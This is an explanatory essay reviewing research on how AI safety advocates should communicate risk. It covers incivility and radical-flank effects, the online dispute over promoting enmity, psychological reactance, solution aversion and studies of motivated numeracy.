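Advocates can accept that confrontation makes some people dislike them and still think it worthwhile, because a polite argument may go unnoticed. Besides attracting attention, incivility can increase interest in politics and even entertain, according to research that Vargiu and colleagues review. Suppose a polite post reaches 10,000 people and persuades 2 percent of them, or 200. A rude post that reaches 20,000 and persuades only 1.5 percent would persuade 300.

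A movement also needs people who will give time and money, and incivility can mobilise existing supporters. An advocate who wants 100 volunteers may reasonably accept the disapproval of thousands of people who would never have helped. The lost approval could still matter later if the movement needs votes or broad support for a law.

Another argument is that anger is evidence of what a speaker really thinks, and that a calm tone can mislead people about how serious the danger is. If someone believes that a company may cause human extinction but discusses it as though it were a minor difference of opinion, listeners may conclude that the belief is insincere.

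Rules of civility can also protect those in power. Vargiu and colleagues describe "civility policing", in which the political establishment invokes good manners to discredit minority views. People who feel shut out may then see rudeness as the only way to be heard. *Beyond Incivility* supports part of this argument by holding that political talk can be valuable to democracy even when incivility is widespread.

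The argument that rudeness attracts attention has the most evidence behind it, but attention helps only if people keep listening. The experiments on opinion change measured reactions to a single discussion or set of posts. Someone who distrusts a speaker after the first message may ignore later ones, and a short experiment would not detect that.

Research on protest gives more reason for caution. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which tactics that break social norms reduced support for a movement. The researchers count inflammatory rhetoric among these tactics, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. Support fell because people identified less with the movement, meaning they felt they had less in common with it. Earlier work had found that such tactics also win publicity. According to Stanford Graduate School of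 Business, the team later extended the work to six experiments, with the same pattern.

Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes University of Queensland research suggesting that disruptive protests may raise awareness of climate change while alienating people from the protesters. An advocate who cares only about the issue might accept that tradeoff, but a group that wants the public to trust its policy advice would find it harder to accept.

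### Whether radicals help moderates

Confrontation might also help advocates who don't use it. A radical flank, a group with more extreme tactics or aims than the rest of its movement, could make moderates look reasonable by comparison or damage the whole movement's reputation. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested these possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 people.

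Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers separately varied whether the first group's aims and tactics were radical or moderate, but always described the second group the same way. In the animal rights experiment, the radical tactics included dousing meat trucks with blood, and some activists advocated violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, activists damaged the property of fossil fuel companies and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars.

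In two experiments, radical tactics by one group increased support for a moderate group, which then seemed less extreme and easier to identify with. The gain was small in both, at about d = 0.14. Radical aims had no consistent effect. In the climate experiment, for example, people supported the moderate group about equally whether the other group wanted to end fossil fuel use within a year or phase out some uses over 15 years.

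In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced average support for the group using them from 3.94 to 2.99. This loss was about four times the moderates' gain, from 5.01 to 5.25. Radical tactics also had no detectable effect on participants' support for climate policies or their intentions to eat less meat. In these experiments, therefore, people became more supportive of a moderate group but not of what the movement wanted.

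Simpson and colleagues point out that their method favoured the moderates, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes contrasts stand out. Outside an experiment, people may hear about an attack months before they meet a moderate activist, and by then they may associate the whole movement with the attack. Opponents can also encourage them to see the two groups as one.

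Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, got mixed results from two further experiments, which compared peaceful movements, violent movements and movements containing both peaceful and violent groups. In Britain, 485 people read about protests over sustainable food at a university, and the presence of violent radicals increased support for the peaceful group. In the United States, 455 people read about protests against fracking, and the contrast between the two groups mainly reduced support for the radicals. In the American experiment, people who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly to the movement's tactics.

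Studies of real events have had mixed results. Dasch and colleagues cite research finding that an unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for protests against austerity, and that the Green Party won fewer votes near acts of environmental sabotage. They also cite a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests that found greater support for key policy goals among conservatives who lived near both violent and nonviolent protests. A 2025 review discussed in Climate Matters' *Study of the month* concludes that a radical flank is more likely to harm a movement's moderates when it uses violence.

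These findings offer little support for the idea that insults would benefit moderate AI safety groups. The experiments tested tactics involving blood, stones and physical harassment, which may affect people differently from harsh words. The findings also suggest that demanding a complete ban on advanced AI would not by itself make testing requirements look moderate, because moderate groups benefited from others' radical tactics rather than their radical aims.

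Whether a moderate group gains also depends on whether the public can tell it apart from the radicals. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices after a threat allegedly made by an activist. The suspect was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI, another advocacy group, both condemned any form of violence. Such statements may help distinguish peaceful campaigners from an alleged offender, but many people who hear about a threat will never see them.

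### The dispute over enmity

Safety advocates also disagree about whether hostile language could make the danger itself worse. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* on LessWrong, a forum where many of them debate. Critch argues that telling groups they are enemies can help make them enemies. In his view, groups that expect to have to destroy each other stop looking for agreements that would benefit both, which makes catastrophic conflict more likely.

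Critch is concerned about how often, how publicly and how emphatically people assert that two sides hate each other. He does not object to conflict itself, since people can disagree strongly and still look for a solution. In Critch's view, a private remark to an uninvolved colleague does little harm, while a prominent post telling one leader that another wants to destroy them does much more. The post can do this harm even if the person writing it believes the claim.

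Critch's public example is a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch doubted this, and was also struck that nobody in the most prominent replies asked whether it was wise to encourage hostility between military leaders and AI developers.

Several commenters replied that enmity is often one-sided, and that a group may be worse off if it fails to notice that another group already treats it as an enemy. One commenter added that fighting back can give the stronger side a reason to negotiate. On this reading, Yudkowsky was warning political leaders about a threat they had missed. A defender of the post agreed that such warnings can help, but said Yudkowsky had criticised Hegseth and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in ways that encouraged hostility on both sides.

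Another objection was that avoiding enmity can distort the truth. One commenter argued, for example, that the relationship between Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman clearly goes beyond ordinary competition. If everyone who knows this stays quiet, policymakers who plan for their companies to cooperate could make serious mistakes. The commenter also warned that people who value honesty may turn against a movement that adjusts what it says for strategic reasons.

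Others thought that politeness would undermine the warning. One wrote that nobody will believe advocates are as worried as they claim if they cannot call people enemies for doing work that could kill everyone. A critic answered that most AI developers do not intend harm and judge the risk differently. The critic argued that calling them evil drives away the researchers whom safety advocates most need to convince.

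Popan and colleagues found that people judge insulting opponents to be less rational, which supports the worry about researchers. Vargiu and colleagues changed the tone of an argument while keeping its content the same, and an advocate can likewise warn of extinction without calling anyone an idiot. But the claim that a company is endangering everyone's life is an accusation, and the people who work there may take offence however politely someone makes it. The experiments on tone cannot show whether advocates should soften or omit a claim like that.

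The two sides also had different audiences in mind. One commenter argued that a movement would be most effective if people inside the companies could support it too. They recommended criticising what developers do without calling them murderers, since people tend to resist being told how to feel about themselves. Another replied that they were not trying to convince AI researchers, because companies would replace anyone who resigned. This commenter thought the aim should be to get others to stop the work.

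Critch's argument concerns governments and companies more than public opinion, and none of these experiments tests it. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether hostile public statements make leaders less willing to cooperate, which is much harder to study than a reader's reaction to a post.

Some of the sharpest disagreement was about force. One commenter wrote that developers who refuse to stop are enemies, and another accused the first of vaguely threatening violence. The second commenter would support laws to imprison people who get rich by building dangerously capable AI, but said that civilisation depends on not crossing the line into violence and that crossing it would be very dangerous. The first replied that threatening anyone now would be unwise, but that people should still be able to discuss the possibility.

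## Why calls to restrict AI provoke resistance

Even a polite warning can annoy people if it tells them what they must do. Psychologists call this response reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that feels threatened. People may also doubt a warning because they dislike the law proposed with it, a tendency called solution aversion. Most of the research on both comes from health and climate communication, so applying it to AI takes some inference.

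### How reactance works

The psychologist Jack Brehm set out reactance theory in 1966. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes its four parts. The first is a freedom, meaning a person's belief that they can act, feel or think in a certain way. The second is a threat, which makes that freedom harder to exercise. The threat arouses the third part, reactance, which is stronger when the freedom matters more to the person. The fourth is the person's attempt to restore the freedom.

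People can restore a freedom directly, for example by drinking after reading a message against alcohol, which researchers call a boomerang effect. They can also restore it indirectly, by thinking less of the person who wrote the message or by denying that heavy drinking is a problem. Denial matters especially for AI, because a demand for action could reduce belief in the danger itself.

According to reactance theory, people cannot feel reactance over a freedom they do not believe they have. Few people expected to train a superintelligence, so a ban on doing so should provoke little reactance from the general public. A call to stop using chatbots should provoke more, because many people use them every day.

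Resistance to an AI ban can depend on what people think it would prohibit. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), AI already in use has the traits that a proposed ban on superintelligence would cover. Readers who accept this may see the ban as a threat to something they do now. The freedoms Brehm describes include attitudes as well as actions, so even people who never use AI may object when an advocate insists that nobody can deny the danger.

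### Measuring anger and counterarguing

Brehm thought that researchers could not measure reactance directly. For decades they inferred it from behaviour, and it became too easy to blame reactance whenever a message failed. In 2005, the communication researchers Dillard and Shen compared four models of reactance in experiments on flossing and student drinking:

- counterarguing alone
- anger alone
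- anger and counterarguing, each with its own effect on persuasion
- anger and counterarguing so closely intertwined that researchers cannot separate their effects

The intertwined model fitted best on both topics, and anger and negative thoughts contributed about equally.

In Dillard and Shen's method, people rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel, on scales from 0 to 4. They also write down what they were thinking as they read. Coders divide these notes into single thoughts, discard feelings and irrelevant thoughts, and count the negative ones. Reynolds-Tylus notes that a reader may be angry for reasons other than a threat to their freedom, such as bad grammar. Researchers therefore also ask whether the message threatened the reader's freedom, using statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me".

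*Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) reports an April 2021 experiment with 190 people in the United States who had not completed their COVID-19 vaccinations. Participants saw a post about the vaccines, supposedly from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Some read "Please choose to get a COVID-19 vaccine when you are eligible", and others read "You MUST get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as you are eligible!"

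The forceful wording raised perceived threat to freedom by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Each extra point of perceived threat went with 0.47 more reactance on a standardized scale, and each unit of reactance went with an attitude to vaccines 0.54 points less favourable, again out of seven. Multiplying the three gives the estimated effect of the wording through reactance:

0.94 × 0.47 × (−0.54) ≈ −0.24

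This is a loss of about a quarter of a point, but only the 0.94 comes directly from random assignment. The researchers measured attitudes to vaccines only after people had read the post, and those who already disliked vaccines may have felt more threatened and angrier because of that dislike. The true loss could therefore be smaller.

### How much persuasion reactance costs

The meta-analysis *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) combined 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) explains that such language made people feel their freedom was under threat, and that this feeling was strongly associated with reactance. The link between reactance and lower persuasion was consistent but fairly weak.

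Results also varied widely between the studies. The researchers counted features such as commands, exclamation marks and statements that the reader had no choice, but the counts did not predict how strongly people reacted.

Li and Shi (2025), in *Message effects on psychological reactance*, combined 33 studies published between 2005 and 2024, with these results:

| Relationship | Correlation (r) |
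|---|---|
| Forceful language and reactance | .20 |
| Forceful language and anger | .21 |
| Forceful language and negative thoughts | .17 |
| Anger and persuasion | −.23 |
| Negative thoughts and persuasion | −.18 |

The correlation of −.23 is for anger alone, not for reactance as a whole. It can still give a rough estimate of how much persuasion forceful language costs. If the language affects persuasion only through reactance, the overall correlation is the product of the two steps:

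.20 × (−.23) = −.046, or about −.05

Using negative thoughts at both steps gives about −.03. A correlation of −.05 is about d = −0.1, half the size of a small effect.

Assuming that forceful wording affects persuasion only through reactance could overstate or understate its harm. Forceful wording might also help by making a recommendation clearer, or do further harm by making the speaker seem arrogant. The link between anger and persuasion is also only a correlation. Some people may get angry because they already reject the message, in which case reactance reduces persuasion even less.

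Researchers often find reactance but less often find a loss of persuasion, partly because smaller effects require larger samples to detect. An experiment needs about 190 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of .20, but about 3,100 to detect one of −.05.

The meta-analysis compares forceful messages with milder ones, and a forceful message can persuade slightly less than a mild one and still persuade. This casts doubt on the claim in Hong Kong Baptist University's *Ditch the directives* that forceful language drives audiences to do the exact opposite of what a speaker asks. *Ditch the directives* also reports that reactance is higher for text-only messages and for messages about habits. Both conditions would apply to an online post telling people to give up chatbots.

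### How solution aversion differs

Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, proposed that people doubt a problem when its usual remedy conflicts with their values. In one of their studies, Republicans and Democrats read a statement about global warming along with possible solutions. According to VICE News, conservatives were more likely to accept the climate science when the solutions relied on new technology and free markets rather than regulation. On the left, supporters of gun control showed similar scepticism in a study about crime.

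Troy Campbell explained the idea in *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (Duke University, 2014): "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." He told VICE News that the effect depends on personal ideology rather than party membership. A libertarian with no party could therefore react the same way as a conservative Republican.

How much solution aversion matters outside experiments is less clear. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Americans who believed more strongly in climate change were also more supportive of climate policy. The link was stronger among Republicans and independents than among Democrats. Belief may have led people to support the policies, but dislike of the policies may also have weakened belief. Campbell and Kay's experiments show that dislike of a policy can affect belief, but they don't measure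 how much this effect contributes to the link outside experiments.

Solution aversion is a response to the remedy, and it can occur even when the speaker asks nothing of the listener. Reactance is a response to pressure on the listener's freedom. Because denying a problem is also a way to restore freedom, a fall in belief does not reveal which process caused it. A researcher could separate them by changing one part of a message at a time:

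| Change to an AI message | If reactance is the cause | If solution aversion is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "You must support a law on safety tests" becomes "You could support a law on safety tests" | Resistance falls | Resistance hardly changes |
| "You must support a law on safety tests" becomes "You must support prizes for safer AI" | Resistance hardly changes | Resistance falls among people who dislike regulation |

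### When a warning sounds like a case for state control

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also proposes pausing advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set safety rules. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control.

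Libertarians want to limit the power of the state, so a warning about AI risk may sound to them like the first step in an argument for government control. The Patriot Post's *Sanders Wants to Criminalize AI* (2026) described AI as a "convenient excuse" for Bernie Sanders to demand that control. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI* associated rogue AI with science fiction and treated politicians who take control of AI as the more realistic danger.

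One commentary questions Sanders's motives, which resembles the attacks on a speaker that reactance can produce, and the other treats rogue AI as fiction, as solution aversion would predict. But neither article can show that dislike of the bill caused its author's doubts, since the author may have had them long before. It can also be reasonable to trust a warning less if the speaker seems to want the policy for other reasons.

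People can also reject a remedy without denying the risk. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of the AI industry, opposed the bill because he thought a permanent, unilateral ban went too far. He still supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary.

Someone with a more collectivist outlook, who sees government as a way for the public to act together, may read the same warning in the opposite way, with companies that build uncontrollable machines as the threat to freedom and the law as its protection. Some evidence suggests that AI itself can provoke reactance. Oh, Nah and Yang surveyed 297 people for *How Autonomy of Artificial Intelligence Technology and User Agency Influence AI Perceptions* and found that those who thought their AI applications were more autonomous also felt a greater threat to their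 freedom and more reactance. These respondents also found the applications more personalised, which offset the negative effect.

Collectivists should also be susceptible to solution aversion. Someone who distrusts large companies might doubt the danger of superintelligence if the proposed remedy is to let a few "responsible" companies build it first. Campbell and Kay's study of crime suggests that this is possible, though it did not concern AI.

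*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that worry about AI does not automatically make people want more state control. When participants chose between forms of AI regulation, those who saw AI as a greater risk more strongly preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Risk perception had less to do with whether they preferred government regulation or self-regulation by industry. An advocate may therefore be able to convince a libertarian of the risk without first changing their view of government.

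Calls for specific safeguards may also provoke less aversion than a general call for more regulation. *AI message testing August 2026* reports that a case for safety guardrails worked with both conservatives and liberals in focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in summer 2026.

### Evidence from climate messages

*The effects of fear appeals on reactance in climate change communication* (Bilfinger, Brummernhenrich and Jucks, 2024) tested whether people resist appeals to change their own behaviour more than appeals to support policies. Participants saw one of several climate messages online, each making one of these appeals and describing either a high or a low threat. The personal appeals made people feel that their freedom was more threatened and produced more reactance than the policy appeals. Describing a high threat made people more afraid but did not significantly change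 the difference between personal and policy appeals.

In a later German experiment, Bilfinger and others compared messages from scientists and activists. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* reports that personal requests, such as to take the bus instead of driving, again seemed more threatening than calls for policies such as speed limits or subsidies. The personal requests also lowered people's opinion of both scientists' and activists' expertise, integrity and good will.

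This is encouraging for AI safety advocates, who mostly ask for rules on companies. A campaign to get people to cancel their chatbot subscriptions would probably provoke more reactance. But the experiments show only that policy appeals provoke less reactance than personal ones, so policy appeals may still provoke some.

Policies that directly restrict people can provoke resistance. In *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation*, Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) studied measures such as car bans and vaccination mandates, using surveys of 49,674 people and six experiments with 4,629 participants. Reactance was greater when a policy was still planned than when it was already in force. Before a policy took effect, people thought more about what they would lose and less about what society would gain, and drawing attention to the gains reduced their reactance.

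A ban on superintelligence is still a proposal, so reactance to it may be near its highest. But it would take away little that most people already have. If personal losses drive the reaction, a ban on future systems should provoke less of it than a ban on existing chatbots.

Reactance also depends on the audience's politics. *When Visual Communication Backfires* (2025) reports two experiments, with 240 and 259 participants, in which conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by every environmental message they saw. Changing a few words in a message may not help much when people already associate its topic with limits on their freedom.

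Researchers disagree more about messages that cite expert consensus, such as the statement that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022), in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, trace the dispute to a 2019 experiment by Y. Ma and others. In that experiment, Republican and independent climate sceptics reported more reactance after reading a consensus message, and this reactance was associated with less support for climate policy.

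Van der Linden and others replied that consensus messages do not cause reactance, although they found that conservatives considered the messages more manipulative than liberals did. In 2021, Chinn and Hart again found more reactance among people who saw a consensus message than among people who saw none, and Republicans accounted for the difference. Van der Linden and others answered that the political difference was too small to be strong evidence.

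Rode and colleagues asked whether the messages changed beliefs about climate change in the wrong direction. They combined 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants:

| Group | Effect on climate attitudes (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.13 |
| Liberals | 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.16 |
| Moderates | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Conservatives | 0.06 | −0.003 to 0.13 |

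The interval for conservatives makes a meaningful backfire unlikely on average. Consensus messages were no less effective among conservatives, relative to liberals, than other climate messages were. Some conservatives may well feel irritated by these messages without moving towards the opposite view. The analysis included too few experiments to rule out a modest difference between liberals and conservatives, and it could have missed particular situations in which the messages backfire.

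The 2023 statement on extinction risk also appealed to expert authority, and the climate results suggest that such a statement is unlikely to make opponents less worried on average. But AI existential risk has no equivalent of the 97 percent figure, and people who know that prominent AI scientists disagree could react differently to such an appeal.

### Giving people a choice

The most direct remedy for reactance is to remind people that the decision is theirs. Researchers have tested short endings such as "The choice is yours. You are free to decide for yourself." Reynolds-Tylus reviews this and several other remedies, with mixed results:

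| Remedy | Findings |
|---|---|
| Ending with a reminder of choice | Less sense of threat in two studies, in one of them only after forceful wording; no benefit in a third |
| Offering a choice of actions | Less reactance in two studies |
| Telling a story instead of making an argument | Less reactance in two studies |
| Warning people that a message may feel controlling | Less reactance in one study; a later study found this only with mild wording |

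The study that found no benefit from reminding people they had a choice used radio advertisements for organ donation, with endings of fewer than ten words, while the endings in the earlier text messages were more than 50 words long. There is more consistent evidence that offering a choice of actions reduces reactance. In one study, people read about five ways to save energy or water, and those who could choose the ones that suited them felt less reactance than those who had to do all five.

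Reynolds-Tylus gives the direction of these results but not their size. Li and Shi's figures suggest an upper limit on their size. If forceful language reduces persuasion by only about a tenth of a standard deviation, removing all the extra reactance it causes would recover only about that much.

Other remedies have been measured more clearly, with discouraging results. Li and Shi found almost no difference in reactance between messages that described the benefits of acting and messages that described the costs of failing to act (r = −.02). In the vaccine experiment, some posts included a joke about childhood ball pits. The joke lowered reactance by 0.17 on the standardized scale because people found the post funny, but it also increased reactance by 0.33 for other reasons, so it raised reactance overall.

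An AI safety advocate cannot honestly say "the choice is yours" about a law that would bind everyone, but can invite listeners to judge the evidence for themselves or offer several policies, such as safety tests, company liability and a pause. Offering several policies might also reduce solution aversion, because a listener could accept the danger without accepting a ban.

Climate Matters suggests another approach, which is to present the danger itself as the threat to freedom and the policy as a way to protect that freedom. This framing would suit warnings about loss of human control over AI, though it is advice rather than a tested result.

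Softer language can also obscure an advocate's position. Reynolds-Tylus notes that people are more likely to understand an explicit message. An advocate who believes only a ban would prevent extinction may mislead people by presenting it as one option among many.

### Reactance in research on AI

Nobody appears to have measured reactance to AI risk warnings themselves. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a survey experiment with 1,200 Americans, tested whether articles about AI risk affected fear of AI, support for regulation and interest in learning or talking about it. These outcomes can show whether a message worked, but not whether people resisted it because they felt it threatened their freedom.

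The closest research concerns persuasion by AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) measured how people in the United States and Britain felt about political campaigns that use AI to contact voters. In the United States, but not in Britain, the use of AI increased perceived threat to freedom more among people who already considered AI risky. For some Americans, then, concern about AI may go with more reactance against it.

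People also accept some warnings about AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 participants, in which warnings reduced AI's effect on political attitudes and beliefs by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval 37 to 60 percent). But these warnings helped people protect their judgment from outside influence. Accepting a ban or restriction on AI means accepting limits, so a call for one could provoke reactance even in someone who would welcome a warning about manipulation.

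## How group loyalty shapes the reading of risk evidence

A warning can also fail to persuade people who don't feel pressured by it and don't object to the proposed remedy. If their friends and colleagues dismiss the danger, believing in it could set them apart. Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, developed a theory of identity-protective cognition, in which people judge evidence in ways that protect their standing in a group they value.

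Critics of the theory agree that opposing groups often read the same evidence differently. But they think people's existing beliefs and whom they trust can explain much of the difference, without a motive to protect an identity.

### Why a false belief can pay

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, start from an individual's incentives. An ordinary person's opinion about climate change or nuclear waste has almost no effect on the danger, because one voter or consumer cannot change policy. But someone who departs from their group's view may lose the trust of friends, face stigma or miss out on work.

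A person can expect to lose far more than they gain by correcting a belief, as these invented figures show. Suppose a catastrophe would cost someone the equivalent of $10 million, and correcting their belief about it has a one in a billion chance of preventing it. The correction is then worth one cent to them. If it also has a 1 percent chance of ending a friendship worth $1,000 to them, its expected cost is $10, a thousand times its benefit.

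Kahan and colleagues describe a psychological defence, which need not be conscious, that steers people away from beliefs that could alienate those they depend on. They consider this rational for the individual, whose opinion expresses loyalty to the group, but potentially disastrous for society if everyone does it.

People with an incentive to agree with their group could voice its opinion while privately doubting it, so the incentive explains what they say better than what they believe. The theory can explain belief only if pretending is hard or people come to believe what it suits them to say. An experiment that records only answers may not distinguish a sincere misreading of the evidence from a show of loyalty.

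Kahan and colleagues also stress that few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans do not divide along group lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example. On most subjects, people decide which experts to believe by consulting others who share their outlook. This usually works well, but it fails when a position on a risk becomes a sign of loyalty to one group against another.

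### Two scales of values

Much of Kahan's work sorts people by their values instead of their party, using two scales. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, explain what each one measures:

| Scale | At one end | At the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy to egalitarianism | Comfortable with clear ranks, as in armies, churches and large companies | Prefers power and status to be shared more equally |
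| Individualism to communitarianism | Wants people free to look after themselves | Values group solidarity and accepts obligations that governments enforce |

The two scales are independent, so a person can hold any combination of positions on them. According to Kahan and colleagues, most disputes about environmental and technological risks are between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians. The first group leans Republican and the second Democratic, but people with strong values of either kind are not especially partisan.

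Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, doubts that many people define themselves by ideology. It treats political outlook as a rough indicator of the groups people do care about, whose members tend to share politically significant values.

The two scales may describe the AI debate better than party affiliation does. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon disagree about most things, but both opposed punishing states for regulating AI. Perhaps both put the community ahead of companies' freedom. If so, opinions on AI would follow the individualism scale more closely than the hierarchy scale, though this is a guess based on the positions of only two politicians.

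### Balanced information about nanotechnology

In *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, Kahan and others tested the theory with an experiment on how about 1,850 Americans responded to balanced information about nanotechnology. Pew Charitable Trusts (2009) reports that some 80 percent had heard little or nothing about the technology beforehand. Even so, 90 percent had a view at the outset on whether its risks outweighed its benefits.

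According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008), people who received balanced information still disagreed about whether the benefits outweighed the risks. People with pro-commerce values tended to conclude that they did. People with egalitarian or communitarian values, who were more inclined to blame industry for inequality and environmental damage, tended to conclude the opposite. Unlike the nasty effect, this division occurred without rude comments.

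The experiment also gave reason to doubt that support for nanotechnology would grow as awareness spread. Some commentators had expected this because polls showed that people who knew about nanotechnology were more likely to think it safe. But people with pro-commerce values were also more likely to know about it in the first place. Kahan explained that technology enthusiasts tend to learn about new inventions before others do. Similarly, if regular users of chatbots worry less about AI than other people, it may be because people who worry less are more likely to become regular users.

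These results show that values affect conclusions, but they don't show that anyone reasoned badly. Connor and colleagues point out that even experts often cannot say exactly how to weigh the risks of such a technology against its benefits. One reader may focus more on the risks and another on the benefits, and both may be reasoning well. To show that loyalty causes mistakes, researchers need a question with a right answer.

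### The skin cream and the gun ban

In 2013, Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults such a question. Each participant saw the results of an invented study and said what they showed. In one version, the study tested a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 223 ÷ 298 = 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 107 ÷ 128 = 83.6% |

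Participants saw the four counts but not the last column. The right answer is that people who used the cream were less likely to get better. Two shortcuts lead to the wrong answer. One is to notice that more users got better than got worse (223 against 75), which ignores the people who did not use the cream. The other is to notice that more users than non-users got better (223 against 107), which ignores the different sizes of the two groups. For other participants, the researchers swapped the column headings, so the same numbers showed the cream working.

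The remaining participants saw the same numbers as results from a study of cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns, with column headings for whether crime had decreased or increased. When the first column was labeled "decrease", the shortcuts suggested that the ban reduced crime, but the full calculation showed the opposite. A liberal who glanced at the 223 would like the answer and could stop there. A conservative had a reason to check it, and one who was good with numbers might find the mistake. Swapping the headings gave liberals the reason to check instead.

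Overall, 59 percent of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. Among the top tenth in numeracy (the ability and inclination to reason with numbers), 75 percent answered correctly when the problem was about the cream, but only 57 percent did when it was about guns.

Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the cream. In the gun versions, people did better when the right answer favoured their side. Among people with low numeracy scores, this advantage was 25 percentage points (plus or minus 10). Among those with high scores it was 45 points (plus or minus 14). Kahan and colleagues concluded that people use their skill with numbers selectively, which they call motivated numeracy. The following estimates show how much more likely highly numerate people were to answer correctly than less numerate people with the same politics:

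| | Right answer favours their side | Right answer favours the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 points (±20) | 11 points (±20) |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 points (±16) | 3 points (±16) |

This finding challenged the common view that the public argues about risks because it does not understand science. If misunderstanding were the cause, the most numerate people should have disagreed least about what the table showed.

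However, the statistical support for that challenge is weak. Polarization increased from 25 points to 45, but the margin of error on that 20-point increase is 16 points, so the true increase could be anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

People in the middle on both politics and numeracy were 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed crime rising after a ban. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggest that many participants, whatever their politics, already expected a ban to fail. If so, people's expectations affected how they read the table even without party loyalty.

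### Two claims, two records

The experiment supports the claims that people read data more accurately when it favours their side and that being good with numbers makes this bias worse. Later research has mostly supported the first claim but gone against the second.

Researchers disagree even about whether one study replicated the motivated numeracy effect. Connor and colleagues tested a European sample of 746 people, most of them British. Some saw a table about a strict immigration policy, and the others saw the one about the skin cream. Connor and colleagues report that they reproduced the effect but found no greater polarization among people with high numeracy. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists the study among the failed replications. The sample was less than half the planned 1,600, so the study could easily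 have missed a moderate effect of numeracy.

In 2020, Connor and colleagues listed four successful replications. In one, Kahan and Ellen Peters repeated their own experiment with 1,596 people. Another, by Nurse and Grant, asked 504 Australians about climate change. In 2023, Stagnaro and colleagues counted the Australian study as the only successful replication by an independent team, against six failures and three mixed results.

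*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021) is one of the more direct tests. Stagnaro and colleagues class its results as mixed. Maguire, Persson and colleagues are more definite about numerical ability, saying in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) that the replication found no evidence that it strengthens motivated reasoning. Persson worked on both the replication and the 2022 paper, so this is close to the replicators' own account.

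Supporters of the original finding questioned whether the failed replications were fair tests. A guest post published by the Cultural Cognition Project (2017) examined whether one of them, by Ballarini and Sloman, was a convincing replication. Kahan and Peters argued that small samples of whoever was available might not represent typical Americans.

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their study to answer this objection. They recruited 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after one of the original researchers confirmed the panel was representative enough. Each participant read a table that had the same numbers as the original and was about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

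People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics (95 percent confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). A given increase in numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by about 11 points, whether or not the answer suited the reader. On gun control, the bias was about 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people. This reverses the original pattern, though the difference could be due to chance.

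This is much stronger evidence than the original experiment, because the sample was twice as large and the result covers five topics. People probably have a fairly modest bias towards their own side, but there is little reason to think that education or skill with numbers makes it worse. Advocates therefore have little basis for relying on the claim that clever people are the hardest to persuade with evidence.

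### Honest disagreement

Even a real bias of nine points may not come from a wish to protect an identity. Druckman and McGrath (2018) argue in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that researchers have trouble telling this motive apart from an attempt to be accurate, because two people who both want the truth may still disagree about which evidence is credible. Their argument leaves open how common motivated reasoning is.

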